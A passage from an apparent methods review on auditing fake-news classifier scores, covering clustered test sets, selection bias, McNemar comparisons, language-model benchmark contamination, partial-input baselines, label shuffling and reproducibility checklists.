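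In the example, *r* = 0.5 gives a design effect of 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5, so the 2,000 articles count as about 2,000/50.5, or 40, independent ones. If the classifier scored 99 percent, the ordinary Wilson interval would be 98.5 to 99.4 percent. With the effective sample size of 40, it would be roughly 89 to 99.9 percent.

| Correlation within publishers | Effective size, 20 publishers × 100 articles | Effective size, 200 publishers × 10 articles |
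|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 0.05 | 336 | 1,379 |
| 0.2 | 96 | 714 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 364 |
| 1 | 20 | 200 |

Collecting more articles from the same 20 sites would barely help. With 1,000 articles per site and *r* = 0.5, the effective size would still be 40. When articles from the same site are very similar, the effective size approaches the number of sites, as *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* explains for patients who share a clinic.

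A correlation of 0.5 is high compared with other fields. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most values in practice lie between 0 and 0.2. The correlation may well be higher for news classifiers on unfamiliar publishers, because RoBERTa's accuracy varied widely between sets of held-out sites, but researchers would have to estimate *r* for each model and dataset. Even when *r* is 0.05, the effective size in the example is only a sixth of the number of articles.

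The formula also assumes clusters of equal size, but publishers differ greatly in size. The average cluster size is reasonable to use if the sizes are similar, and the largest is the cautious choice. Clustered standard errors account for the clusters directly, but Bowyer and colleagues found that these also gave inaccurate intervals on small tests. In their simulations, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters was reliable at every test size they tried.

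Whether the clusters matter depends on what a score is meant to measure. ISOT's interval of 98.9 to 99.3 percent applies only to other articles from the same publishers. Because all of ISOT's real articles come from Reuters, we can't use it to estimate how much accuracy on real news varies between publishers.

### Choosing the best of many results

A score is also too high if a researcher tries several versions of a classifier on the test set and reports the best one, because the best score is usually partly due to luck. The versions may differ in the model, the split of the data, or the random seed used in training.

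Suppose 20 versions of a classifier each have a true accuracy of 80 percent, and a researcher tests each on 69 articles. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/69), or 4.8 points. If the versions' errors are independent, the highest of the 20 scores will average about 89 percent, which is about 1.9 standard errors above 80 percent. The researcher would report a nine-point improvement over a typical version even though all 20 are equally accurate.

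| Versions tried | Expected best score, 69 articles | 221 articles | 7,766 articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 10 | 87% | 84% | 81% |
| 20 | 89% | 85% | 81% |
| 50 | 90% | 86% | 81% |

Chance can produce a perfect score on a small test set. A classifier with a true accuracy of 95 percent has a 3 percent chance of making no errors on 69 articles. Over 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one perfect score is about 45 percent.

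The real bias is usually smaller, because different models tend to misclassify the same difficult articles. If the correlation between the models' errors is 0.75, their scores differ by half as much as they would if the errors were independent, and the bias from picking the best of 20 falls from about nine points to four or five. Scores from different random splits are closer to independent, since each split has mostly different test articles.

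A confidence interval around the best test score doesn't correct for choosing the model by that score, because the formula assumes that the researcher chose the model before seeing the test results. The standard remedy is to choose the model on the validation set and use the test set once. The winner's validation score is then too high, but the choice doesn't bias its test score. Verma did this and left the models' settings at fixed defaults. With only 31 validation articles, as in the graph version of PolitiFact, the choice depends largely on chance, so the researcher may end up with a mediocre model, though its test score is still unbiased. Averaging over several runs, as Dou and colleagues did, also avoids reporting only the luckiest run.

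Selection can happen across papers too. If many teams use the same public test set and only those that beat the previous record publish, the published record will be too high even if each team tested a single model.

Picking the best of many models by their test scores inflates accuracy very little on a test set as large as ISOT's. With 50 equally good models at 99.1 percent accuracy on 7,766 articles, it would add about a quarter of a percentage point.

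### Comparing two models on the same articles

Checking whether two models' confidence intervals overlap is a crude way to tell whether one is better, because it ignores that both were tested on the same articles. An article that both models get right, or both get wrong, doesn't help to decide between them.

McNemar's test compares two models using only the articles that exactly one of them classifies correctly. Verma applied it to the two best linear classifiers on ISOT, a passive-aggressive classifier (the linear model with 68 errors) and a linear SVM. The two classifiers disagreed on only 19 of the 7,766 articles. The other counts in the table follow from their accuracies.

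| | SVM right | SVM wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Passive–aggressive right | 7,687 | 11 |
| Passive–aggressive wrong | 8 | 60 |

If the two models were equally accurate, each of their 19 disagreements would be equally likely to favor either one, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 8 to 11 would be 0.65. The split is therefore no evidence that either model is better. The passive–aggressive classifier had the higher validation score, 0.9924 against 0.9922, but that difference comes from a few articles and is not enough to name it the best model.

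The test can detect small differences when they are consistent. If the same 19 disagreements had split 4 to 15, *p* would have been 0.02, although the gap in accuracy would have been only 0.14 points. A comparison that treated the two scores as coming from separate test sets would detect only gaps of about 0.3 points or more. Verma also compared the passive–aggressive classifier with logistic regression, whose F1 was 0.9 points lower, and chance was not a plausible explanation for that difference (*p* = 3 × 10⁻¹²).

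McNemar's test requires each model's answer for every article, which papers rarely publish. But the totals alone can rule out a significant result. If one model gets five more articles right than another, the p-value is lowest when their answers differ on only those five. Even then, it equals the probability that five coin tosses all land the same way, which is 2 × 0.5⁵, or 0.063, above the usual threshold of 0.05. A significant result therefore requires a gap of at least six articles, which is 2.7 percentage points on PolitiFact's 221 test articles and 8.7 points on a test set of 69.

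By this standard, GPT-4.1's one-article lead over the trained network is not evidence of a difference. Liu and colleagues also report that Qwen3-8B's accuracy dropped from 78.3 to 76.0 percent when they removed the links between accounts from its input, which they take as a sign that the links are important. The drop is five articles, so it can't be significant on this test set, regardless of which articles the model got right with and without the links.

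## Language models that already know the test items

The researchers who used GPT-4.1 to classify PolitiFact's 221 test articles gave it no labelled examples and didn't train it, so they couldn't have put test articles in its training set by mistake. But OpenAI had already trained it on an enormous amount of text, and outsiders don't know whether that text included FakeNewsNet, the articles in it or PolitiFact's verdicts on them.

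Splitting a dataset by publisher or date controls what a researcher shows a classifier, but not what a language model's developer has already collected from the web. If the model's training data includes test items, their labels or reports about them, the model may recall an answer instead of working it out. Researchers call this benchmark contamination.

Contamination matters for newer results, in which researchers simply ask a large language model for a verdict on a claim or an article. It can't explain the scores near 99 percent on ISOT, because a word-count classifier trained only on ISOT's training articles scores about as high as a transformer.

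### How the answer reaches the model

One statement in LIAR is Donald Trump's claim that US growth is "never below zero". A language model could have read the statement and its label in LIAR's data file. It could also have read PolitiFact's article on the claim, or the government statistics that PolitiFact used.

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) groups the ways a model can already know about test items by which remedies fail to block them. Keeping a test set private blocks only the first route, which is exposure to the test items themselves. If Wang had never published LIAR, PolitiFact's article and the growth figures would still be online, where a model could read them. A model may also have read how an event turned out after someone made the claim, or have seen so many similar items that it recognises the pattern of a new one.

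The remaining route is leakage during the test, which helps even a model that has never seen the claim before. Many fact-checking systems search the web for evidence, and the search may return a fact-check whose verdict the model can copy. It may also return articles that are newer than the claim. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (Lu and Setiawan, 2026) gives the example of the claim that COVID-19 was made in a laboratory. For a time, Facebook removed posts that made this claim, but it allowed them again in May 2021 after the idea had attracted serious attention. A system that judges a post from 2020 using articles from 2021 has information that no fact-checker had when the post appeared.

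### Adding contamination on purpose

Developers rarely publish their training data, so researchers usually can't look up what a model was trained on. But they can train a model on test material themselves and measure how much its score rises.

Xu and Yan (2025), in *TripleFact*, did this with GPT-4o-mini. Their framework combines three tests:

- 200 news stories that they wrote in the style of PolitiFact's material, half of them fake
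- claims based on posts that they collected from X over seven days, which the models judged with the help of search results
- statements from LIAR2 with the names replaced

They scored 17 models, but their headline figure, that contamination inflates performance by up to 23 percent, comes from GPT-4o-mini alone. After they fine-tuned it on labeled test material, its score on the claims from X rose from 0.62 to 0.85, a gain of 23 points, or 37 percent of the original score. On the handwritten stories it rose from 0.40 to 0.52. These results show how much seeing the answers can raise a model's score, but not how contaminated the models in ordinary use are.

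The framework's overall score rose only from 0.53 to 0.56 after contamination. Xu and Yan calculate this score by averaging the first two tests and multiplying the result by 1 plus the change in accuracy when the names are replaced. Contamination raised the average from 0.51 to 0.685, but replacing the names now lowered accuracy by 18 points, and 0.685 × 0.82 is 0.56. They take the stable score as evidence that the framework resists contamination. But nothing in the formula makes the penalty for lost accuracy match the rise in the average, so the two may have cancelled out partly by luck.

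The results imply that the 17 unaltered models were about 20 to 41 percent accurate on LIAR2's six ratings, so none of them can have memorised most of the labels. Replacing the names changed accuracy by less than 5 points for 15 of the models, and seven became more accurate.

A second experiment varied the type of contamination. In *SSA* (Semantic Sensitivity Amplifier), Xu, Yan and colleagues (2025) compared nine models of 500 million to 72 billion parameters with four versions of each that they had trained further on different material. This made 45 variants in total, including the originals. The table gives accuracy on LIAR2 for three of the nine, all from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series.

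| Material added | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 72 billion | 72 billion, names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3% | 24.4% | 29.2% | 23.4% |
| Text on related topics | 28.8% | 26.5% | 32.9% | 25.6% |
| Information about the dataset | 29.2% | 29.8% | 33.5% | 27.6% |
| Statements without labels | 31.1% | 32.2% | 34.5% | 28.2% |
| Statements with labels | 32.5% | 45.7% | 51.3% | 30.3% |

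Accuracy rose at every step for eight of the nine models, and the ninth model's fell by one point at one step. For the largest model, the three milder kinds of contamination added between 4 and 5 points, and the labelled statements added 22.

The smallest model's score may have risen from 16.3 to 28.8 percent mainly because the model learned to answer "false" more often. Guessing among six ratings gives 16.7 percent, and "false", the most common rating, makes up 28.8 percent of LIAR2, so remembering facts probably explains little of the increase.

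Even the 72-billion-parameter model got only about half the statements right after training on them with their labels, so training on an answer doesn't guarantee that a model can recall it. *Real-time Factuality Assessment from Adversarial Feedback* (Chen, Huang and Dhingra, 2024) reports a similar result for the two-class version of LIAR. GPT-4o was 70.9 percent accurate from memory and 75.6 percent with Google search, although PolitiFact's verdicts had been online for years.

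### Replacing or hiding the names

The SSA experiment also replaced the names to detect contamination, on the assumption that a model that judges a statement by its content should give the same answer about an invented politician as about a real one. Xu and colleagues multiply the drop in accuracy by the share of answers that change, then by 100. For the original 72-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell by 5.7 points and 38.7 percent of the answers changed, which gives 0.057 × 0.387 × 100, or 2.2. The result for the version trained on the labels is 13.4.

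They report correlations of at least 0.97 between this number and accuracy for models with 3 billion parameters or more. The correlations are high partly because the drop is calculated from the accuracy, and each one uses only five versions of a model. The number is also hard to interpret for a single model. It was 2.40 for the original 32-billion-parameter model and 2.25 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had trained on the labels, so an auditor couldn't tell from these two values alone which model had trained on them.

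A bigger problem is that changing the names can change whether a claim is true. "Germany has more people than France" becomes false if the two countries trade places. Invented names avoid such reversals but can make a claim impossible to check. One LIAR2 statement says Trump boasted in a book that atheism helps him in business. The altered version attributes the boast to "Rylan Thorne", whom a short note describes as a businessman and politician. Thorne has no books to check, so the original label no longer has any basis. A model might well change its answer for that reason, and the method would count the change as a sign of contamination. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee a replacement preserves the meaning.

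The check makes more sense when the model also receives evidence with the same replacements, because the evidence can then determine the answer. *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this in a benchmark with planned monthly updates.

Lu and Setiawan tested the model Qwen3-14B, without giving it any evidence, on 2,554 claims from AVeriTeC, a benchmark of real-world claims that fact-checkers have judged. When they replaced the names in the claims with placeholders such as "[PERSON_1]", accuracy fell only from 71.0 to 67.8 percent, but the share of true claims that the model labelled true fell from 42 to 13 percent. The model had become much more likely to answer "false", which had little effect on its accuracy because 68 percent of the claims are false.

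To find out how much of Qwen's drop came from losing cues to outcomes it had memorised, Lu and Setiawan repeated the test with GPT-2-XL, an old model whose training data end in 2017, before nearly all of the claims. The share of true claims it recognised rose from 39 to 69 percent. They conclude that the lost cues caused most of Qwen's drop.

That conclusion seems too confident. GPT-2-XL was only 60.6 percent accurate on the original claims, worse than always answering "false", so there was little knowledge for masking to remove. Placeholders can also make a claim look suspicious. Xu and colleagues found that labels like "Variable 1" made models more likely to call statements fake. In one of Lu and Setiawan's examples, the masking software labeled COVID-19 as a person, which turned the claim into one about a country developing a vaccine to fight "[PERSON_1]". Qwen's confidence in the claim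 fell from 1.00 to 0.00, which is reasonable because a vaccine against a person makes no sense.

Lu and Setiawan compare true and false claims to try to rule out a general shift toward answering "false". Qwen's confidence that a claim was true fell by an average of 0.28 for true claims and 0.09 for false ones, but true claims started higher. The share of claims that Qwen labeled true dropped by 69 percent among the true ones (from 42.1 to 13.1 percent) and by 59 percent among the false ones (from 15.4 to 6.3 percent), so the relative difference is much smaller. The experiment shows that Qwen depends heavily on names, but it can't distinguish memory of how a story ended from general knowledge about the people and places in it.

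### Testing on newer claims

A model can't have memorised a claim first made after its knowledge cut-off, the date its training data ends. Testing on newer claims resembles a chronological split, but the dividing date depends on the model, so a test set goes out of date as developers release models with later cut-offs.

*VeriTaS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds 1,000 fact-checked claims every quarter. Models rate each claim from −1 (unacceptable as presented) to 1 (acceptable), and the error is the average squared distance from the correct rating. Always answering 0 would give an error of at most 1. Without web search, the models' average error rose from roughly 0.6 on claims from before their knowledge cut-offs to above 0.8 on later claims, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from around 0.3 to over 0.7. Newer claims involve more videos, which are harder to check, but the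 error also rose on text-only claims.

Other changes over time can hide memorisation or look like it. Chen and colleagues tested language models on several years of claims from two fact-checking sites. On Snopes, GPT-4o was almost perfect on old claims and got worse around its cut-off. On PolitiFact, the models kept improving after their cut-offs. RoBERTa, which has far less world knowledge, also did better on recent PolitiFact claims, and the trend remained when the researchers removed the speaker and date or paraphrased the claims. After reading some of the false claims, they concluded that recent ones were more sensational and easier to spot. A model that had memorised old verdicts could therefore score just as well on new claims because the new ones were easier.

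A new claim can also be about old facts. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) collected 901 claims that fact-checkers had examined in the last quarter of 2025. One, from December 2025, said an English town had cancelled its New Year's Eve fireworks so that a walrus could sleep. Scarborough had done so in 2022, and the news was widely reported. Another said Barron Trump had announced a 2028 Senate run. A model that knows his year of birth and the minimum age for senators can work out that he would be too young, although that doesn't prove he announced nothing.

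To find such claims, the researchers asked six models to write a fact-check of each claim from memory. They then compared the evidence in these texts with that in the professional fact-checks, using three measures of similarity, and flagged a claim if all three scores exceeded the threshold. This flagged 17.1 to 29.3 percent of the claims, depending on the model.

These shares are rough estimates. On a sample of 180 claims, two of the measures agreed with human judgments only 76 and 82 percent of the time, even though the researchers had chosen the thresholds to fit that sample. The highest share is for a Qwen model whose training cut-off is unknown, so its training data may include text about some of the claims. The method also flagged more claims for GPT-4o-Mini (23 percent) than for GPT-5.2 (17 percent), although GPT-4o-Mini's cut-off is almost two years earlier. The result probably depends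 partly on how a model writes, and not only on what it learned in training.

He and colleagues then let the models search the web and give verdicts. All six were more accurate on the flagged claims, by 5 to 11 points. Because these claims are a minority, they raised each model's accuracy on the whole set by only 1 to 3 points. That can still matter when models' scores are close. Gemini 3.0 Flash had the highest macro F1 on the flagged claims, and GPT-5.2 had the highest on the rest.

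It is debatable whether all of this is contamination. He and colleagues count a model as contaminated if it already knows enough of the evidence that human fact-checkers used, because they want to test whether a system can find evidence. By that definition, working out Barron Trump's age counts against a model, although someone testing whether a model can reason about a new claim would consider it a success.

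### Dating the evidence

Evidence can leak the answer even when a claim is newer than the model's cut-off, so researchers also have to check when each piece of evidence was published. Lu and Setiawan checked AVeriTeC's evidence using dates in web addresses, page metadata and, as a last resort, web archives. They had already removed evidence from fact-checking sites, which might state the verdict. They gave Qwen3-14B up to five pieces of evidence per claim, drawn either from everything in the benchmark or only from pages they could date to the day of the claim or earlier.

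| Claims | Number | Accuracy, earlier evidence only | Accuracy, all evidence | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With no evidence datable to before the claim | 1,361 | 74.6% | 83.5% | 9.0 |
| With some such evidence | 1,152 | 82.4% | 85.5% | 3.1 |
| All | 2,513 | 78.2% | 84.4% | 6.3 |

(The differences come from unrounded figures.)

Lu and Setiawan write that 3.1 of the 6.3 points are strict hindsight, but the 3.1 applies only to the second group, which is 46 percent of the claims and so contributes about 1.4 points to the overall difference. The other 4.9 points come from claims for which the model received no evidence in the stricter test. Some of the missing evidence was newer than the claim, but some was removed only because it had no reliable publication date, as was true of 60 percent of the evidence. The experiment therefore shows that removing undated and later evidence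 lowers the score, but not how much of the drop is due to hindsight.

On a second benchmark, QuanTemp++, the difference was only 0.05 points. About 91 percent of the evidence the model received would have passed the date filter, so little could leak.

A small difference can also mean that a system isn't using its evidence. Lu and Setiawan trained a small classifier on Qwen's internal representation of each AVeriTeC claim and its evidence. Using all the evidence instead of only the earlier evidence changed the classifier's accuracy by one point. The classifier relied mostly on what Qwen had learned in training. When they restricted how much of that information it could use, it became more sensitive to the later evidence.

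Systems that search the live web are harder to control. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested the date filters of two search engines and found information from after the cutoff date in 33.2 percent of the pages from Google and 34.5 percent of those from DuckDuckGo. One reason is that sites update old pages without changing the date, or show current headlines beside an old article. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a stricter setup for testing forecasts, which combines the search engine's filter with a language model that checks the text for later information, uses old snapshots of pages such as Wikipedia articles, and blocks sites that publish the outcome. Even perfect date filtering would not remove what the model remembers from its training.

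LiveFact tests models on claims about 737 news events in November 2025, using the evidence available three days before each event, on the day and three days after. A language model wrote the 4,392 claims, and people checked them. In one version of the test, the correct answer is "ambiguous" whenever the evidence so far can't settle the claim, so a model that gives the eventual verdict too early is marked wrong. Three days before the event, 84.2 percent of the claims are ambiguous, so always answering "ambiguous" would have scored slightly higher than the most accurate model, Qwen3-32B, which scored 82.8 percent. Llama-3.3-70B, which usually answered "real" or "fake", scored 23.7 percent.

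### When recalling an answer is useful

Recognising an old claim can be useful, as with reposted articles. The walrus story was three years old when it returned, and a user asking about it would have wanted the right answer whether or not it came from the model's memory. Xu and Yan make the related point that "contamination" describes a fault in a test and doesn't apply to a model in use. On this view, a benchmark that rewards memory measures a useful ability.

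That is fair if the score describes how well a model handles claims that have already been checked. Suppose a model is right about 95 percent of familiar claims and 65 percent of new ones. It would score 95 percent on a benchmark of familiar claims. If only a fifth of the claims that users bring are familiar, it will be right 71 percent of the time. The benchmark doesn't measure accuracy on new claims, so the score would still be 95 percent if the model were right about only half of them. Rothermel and colleagues note that real fact-checking usually targets newly emerging claims, so accuracy on new claims matters most to fact-checkers.

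Verdicts that a model has memorized can also go out of date. A model that learned in 2020 to treat the laboratory claim as definitely false would have scored well on a benchmark from that year but given users an outdated answer a year later.

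## How to audit a reported score

An audit should start with the easiest checks, because their results can make later ones unnecessary. If a model's input included ISOT's subject field, for example, there is no need to test it on new publishers. The first checks require only the paper, the next require the dataset and a few minutes of computing, and the last require data that someone else collected.

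### The order of checks

| Check | Result that raises concern | Cause it points to | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find out where the labels came from | Each publisher or source dataset has only one label | Publisher cues | Leaks within sources that have both labels |
| Recalculate the scores from the paper's own counts | Figures that can't all be true | Misprints, or different test sets for different results | Leakage, because inflated scores add up too |
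| Train on part of the input, such as metadata, titles, or claims without evidence | Score well above the majority rate | A revealing field, or wording that goes with one label | Cues that only appear in the whole input |
| Train a word-count model, first on all the training data and then on 1–2 percent of it | Score close to the neural network's | Obvious differences in vocabulary or style | That the task is easy for a legitimate reason |
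| Shuffle the labels and retrain | ROC-AUC clearly above 0.5 | Faulty code | A biased dataset |
| Search for copies across the split | Many test articles with a copy in training | Memorised articles | Paraphrases that the search missed |
| Hold out publishers, topics or dates | A large drop, or very different scores on different splits | Cues tied to particular publishers or stories | Cues that most unreliable publishers share |
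| Test on another dataset | Accuracy near the majority rate | Something peculiar to the first dataset | That the datasets define fake news differently |
| Calculate a confidence interval | Interval wider than the claimed improvement | A small test set | Bias, which more articles of the same kind won't remove |

The confidence interval takes only a minute to calculate, but it comes last because it only matters if the score has passed the other checks. If the test set has fewer than a few hundred items, the interval is worth calculating first. For a language model, the audit should also check accuracy on claims newer than the model's knowledge cut-off.

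The second check is simple arithmetic. The number of correct answers must be a whole number, and precision, recall and the number of fake test articles together determine the number of errors. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) is devoted to checks of this kind.

Zhou and colleagues recommend looking at the word-count model's strongest words as well as its score. A small gap between this model and the best neural network may only mean that the task is easy. If the strongest words also have nothing to do with the task, as with the celebrity names in FakeNewsNet, the dataset is probably biased.

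Computing time is rarely an obstacle. Verma's linear experiments on ISOT covered 20 conditions and took about twelve minutes on one processor. The main DistilBERT runs took another 32 minutes on a laptop's graphics chip. Finding out who published the articles, reading a sample of them to check the labels, and getting the classifier's code all take longer.

### Withholding part of the input

A partial-input baseline, such as the metadata-only baseline, is a model trained without information that the task should require. If it still scores well, the labels must be predictable for some other reason.

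The idea became widely known through natural language inference, the sentence-pair task that SNLI tests. In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues and, separately, Poliak and colleagues trained models on only the second sentence, called the hypothesis. These models did much better than chance because crowd workers had written many of the hypotheses, and their habits made the labels predictable. For instance, a worker who needed a contradiction could add "not" or "nobody".

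A researcher can withhold either the claim or the evidence from a fact-checking model. In *Automatic Fake News Detection*, Hansen, Hansen and Chaves Lima (2021) tried each separately, using claims from PolitiFact and Snopes. The evidence was the text of each claim's top ten Google results, excluding results from the site that had checked the claim. They reasoned that a model that weighs the evidence against the claim should do better with both than with either alone. The table gives their results for BERT. The last row is calculated from the share of claims with each label.

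| Input | PolitiFact accuracy | PolitiFact macro F1 | Snopes accuracy | Snopes macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 27.5% | 0.282 | 53.3% | 0.312 |
| Evidence only | 35.1% | 0.359 | 53.1% | 0.321 |
| Claim and evidence | 28.5% | 0.292 | 55.6% | 0.313 |
| None (always the most common label) | 19.8% | 0.055 | 64.3% | 0.157 |

On PolitiFact, BERT did best when it was given only the evidence, without the claim. Hansen and colleagues conclude that such models exploit a signal in the evidence instead of reasoning about the claim. They point out that "the earth is round" and "the earth is flat" could produce the same search results, in which case a model that sees only the evidence would give both claims the same verdict and get one wrong.

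The PolitiFact gap is too large to be chance, since the test set has about 2,700 claims. But search results usually repeat words from the query, so the evidence-only model's input probably included much of the claim. A network can also learn to ignore an input that doesn't help, so the drop from 35.1 to 28.5 percent suggests that the training went badly, not that the claims were useless. A random forest, a simpler model, gained about a point from having both the claim and the evidence. The Snopes differences are too small to support either interpretation.

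Another possible explanation is that some search results repeat the fact-checkers' verdict. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (2022) separated evidence that leaks the fact-check from evidence that doesn't. On Snopes claims, a model given only the claim did better than one given only unleaked evidence. With leaked evidence, the evidence-only model at best matched the claim-only model. On PolitiFact, however, the claim-only model did much worse than the evidence-only model.

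The claim also partly predicts the label in newer benchmarks. For *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) trained a word-count model on the claims of four datasets. It beat random guessing by 6.5 points of macro F1 on SciFact (scientific claims written by experts), 13.7 on AVeriTeC, 15.0 on ClimateFEVER and 26.7 on ClimateCheck (social media claims about the climate).

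This model's gain over guessing is a better sign of a shortcut than its lead over systems that search for evidence. On ClimateCheck, it was 60 percent accurate, while the two best such systems from a 2025 fact-checking competition scored 37 and 40 percent. That comparison exaggerates the problem because the competition systems were built for a different dataset. The evidence they found may also have been poor. Llama 3.1 70B, a language model that Usmanova and colleagues didn't train on any of the datasets, was 19 points less accurate on ClimateCheck with search results than without them.

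A classifier that sees only a news article, with no outside evidence, is a partial-input baseline. A 99 percent score from it should raise the same suspicion as a high score from a hypothesis-only model.

The reverse test keeps the style and changes the facts. In *SoK*, Xiao and Mayer (2023) ran this test on a neural network that other researchers had published in 2021. Their replication of it was 99.5 percent accurate on ISOT. They then collected 100 articles each from Reuters and the *New York Times* and made half of them false by changing names, numbers or verbs. The network was about 50 percent accurate on both sets. It labelled 73.5 percent of the altered *Times* articles true, compared with 71.4 percent of the unaltered ones, so the changes had little effect on its labels.

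The Reuters figures are inconsistent. The network reportedly labelled all the unaltered articles in the mixed Reuters set false. Those articles are half of the original set, so the network could have been at most 50 percent accurate on that original set, but Xiao and Mayer report 72.7 percent. Either something changed between the two runs or one of the figures is wrong. The *Times* result doesn't have this problem and is the better evidence.

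### Shuffling the labels

In a label permutation test, a researcher randomly shuffles the labels among the articles. This keeps the numbers of fake and real labels the same but removes the connection between each label and its article. The researcher then repeats the whole procedure, from cleaning the text to scoring the test set. If the code is correct, the classifier should do no better than guessing.

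On a test set of 7,766 articles, the standard error is about 0.007, so Verma's ROC-AUC of 0.497 is indistinguishable from 0.5. On 69 articles, the standard error would be about 0.07, and a single result of 0.6 could easily be due to chance. With small test sets, it makes sense to repeat the shuffle many times and average the results.

Shuffling the labels exposes faulty code because it breaks every link between text and labels in the dataset. If the model can still predict the test labels, the procedure must have leaked them. One such fault is selecting words by how well they match the labels before splitting the data into training and test sets. Suppose the code picks the best 50 of 20,000 words using all 400 articles in a small dataset. If the words occur independently and each appears in half of the articles, the ROC-AUC would typically be above 0.9 even with shuffled labels. Selecting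 the words using only the training articles would bring it back to about 0.5.

For the same reason, the test can't detect a biased dataset. In ISOT, the tag "(Reuters)" predicts the label almost perfectly. After the labels are shuffled, nearly half of the articles with the tag are labelled fake, so the tag no longer predicts the label and the ROC-AUC falls to 0.5. A dataset without shortcuts would give the same result. Verma's 0.497 is good evidence that the code works, but the score would have been just as close to 0.5 if every label in ISOT depended only on the publisher.

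Shuffling the labels exposes some leaks only if it happens before any features are calculated from them. For example, code might calculate the share of each author's articles that are labelled fake and give this number to the model. If the calculation includes the test articles, it leaks their labels. When the labels are shuffled before this step, the leak remains and the score stays high, which shows that something is wrong. Shuffling them afterwards hides the leak because the number no longer matches the labels. The test misses ISOT's subject field either way, because the field is a stored column that stays with its article when the labels move.

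### A worked example

A hypothetical paper reports 99.2 percent accuracy, 99.1 percent precision and 99.3 percent recall for a fine-tuned transformer. Its dataset combines ISOT's 44,898 articles with 8,102 from collection A and 7,000 from collection B, for a total of 60,000. The training set is a random 80 percent of these articles, and the test set is the other 12,000, half of them fake. The paper compares the model with three other neural networks and provides no code.

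A reader can learn a lot from this description alone.

- **The scores are consistent.** A recall of 99.3 percent means 42 missed fakes out of 6,000, and a precision of 99.1 percent means about 54 false alarms. That makes 96 errors, or 0.8 percent of 12,000.
- **Chance isn't the explanation.** The 95 percent interval runs from 99.0 to 99.3 percent. Even picking the best of 50 equally good models would add only about 0.2 points.
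- **The authors removed no duplicates when they merged the data,** because the three sizes add up to exactly 60,000. Unless they did so earlier, ISOT's surplus copies are still there, and about 16 percent of the test articles have an exact copy in training. If the model got all of those right, it was still 99.0 percent accurate on the rest.
- **ISOT can't account for the whole score.** About 3,020 test articles come from A and B. Even if all 96 errors were among them, the model was 96.8 percent accurate on those collections, so they must be easy too.

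Three quarters of the labels depend only on the publisher, so the reader can already reject the claim that 99.2 percent measures how well the model detects false stories. The text doesn't reveal why A and B are easy, which columns the model received or whether the code works. The reader could ask the authors these questions (the percentages are examples):

| Question | Answer that weakens the claim | Answer that supports it |
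|---|---|---|
| Which columns did the model receive? | All of them. ISOT's subject field gives the label away, and the audit can stop. | Title and body only. No metadata field explains the score. |
| What are the labels in A and B? | A is all fake and B all real. The model may only be telling the collections apart. | Both contain fake and real articles. Something else makes them easy. |
| What happens if you shuffle the labels and rerun the code? | ROC-AUC of 0.8. The code leaks labels, and no score from it is reliable. | ROC-AUC of 0.5. The dataset may still be biased. |
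| How does a word-count model do on the same split? | 98.5%. Vocabulary explains almost everything. | 85%. The transformer uses something else, which could still be style. |
| How accurate is the model on test articles without a near-copy in training? | 90%. Near-copies make up most of the test set. | 99%. Copies hardly matter. |
| How accurate is it on unseen publishers? | 70%. It mostly recognises publishers. | 95%. It has learned something that many publishers share. |
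| How accurate is it on fact-checked articles from elsewhere? | 60%. The result doesn't carry over. | 90%. The model deserves serious attention. |

The answer about unseen publishers can only cover A and B, because ISOT doesn't name the sites behind its fake articles.

Suppose the model received only the title and body, the code passes the permutation test, and A and B each have both labels. If the word-count model scores 98.5 percent and the transformer scores 70 percent on unseen publishers, the paper shows that a transformer can separate articles from these sources, and that a much simpler model does so nearly as well. If the word-count model scores 85 percent and the transformer reaches 95 percent on unseen publishers and 90 percent on fact-checked articles, the original claim becomes much more plausible. The next step would be to alter the facts in some true articles and check whether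 the model labels them fake.

A paper's authors may well not answer a request for code or data. Bozarth and Budak found code links in three of 17 papers on fake news classifiers, and five of the 14 other teams replied to their emails. Xiao and Mayer looked for the code and data of 50 papers on how misinformation spreads through networks, and found complete methods or data for 14. They wrote to 27 authors, of whom nine replied and six sent code or partial data. Researchers in other fields also often fail to share data. Kapoor and colleagues cite a study of 1,792 papers, mostly biomedical, whose authors had promised to share their data on request but didn't do so for 93 percent of the papers.

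A detail missing from a paper isn't evidence of a mistake, but it leaves the claim unverified. If all three collections are public, a reader can quickly rebuild the corpus and train a word-count model on it. Rebuilding the transformer is less certain to work. Kapoor and colleagues also cite an attempt to reproduce 255 machine learning papers from their text alone that failed for 93 of them.

### Checklists for authors

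Readers wouldn't have to ask these questions if researchers included the answers in their papers. The REFORMS checklist, agreed on by 19 researchers from several fields, has 32 items in eight groups: study goals, computational reproducibility, data quality, preprocessing, modelling, data leakage, metrics and uncertainty, and generalisability.

Three items deal directly with leakage. Authors have to show that data preparation and modelling used only the training data, say how they handled duplicates and related examples, and explain why each input is legitimate. Kapoor and colleagues warn about "Frankenstein datasets", which merge several sources and can contain the same data twice.

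The most useful items for ISOT are in other groups. They require authors to state which population their claim is about and explain why their data represent it. A paper about fake news in general would have to justify using one news agency and a set of blacklisted sites to represent all news.

Kapoor and Narayanan's model info sheets are a shorter alternative that focuses on leakage. Researchers use them to argue that training and test data are cleanly separated, that every input is legitimate, and that the test set comes from the population the claim is about. Researchers who removed duplicates and metadata from ISOT could make the first argument easily and the second with some effort, but they could make the third only by narrowing their claim to the publishers in that dataset.

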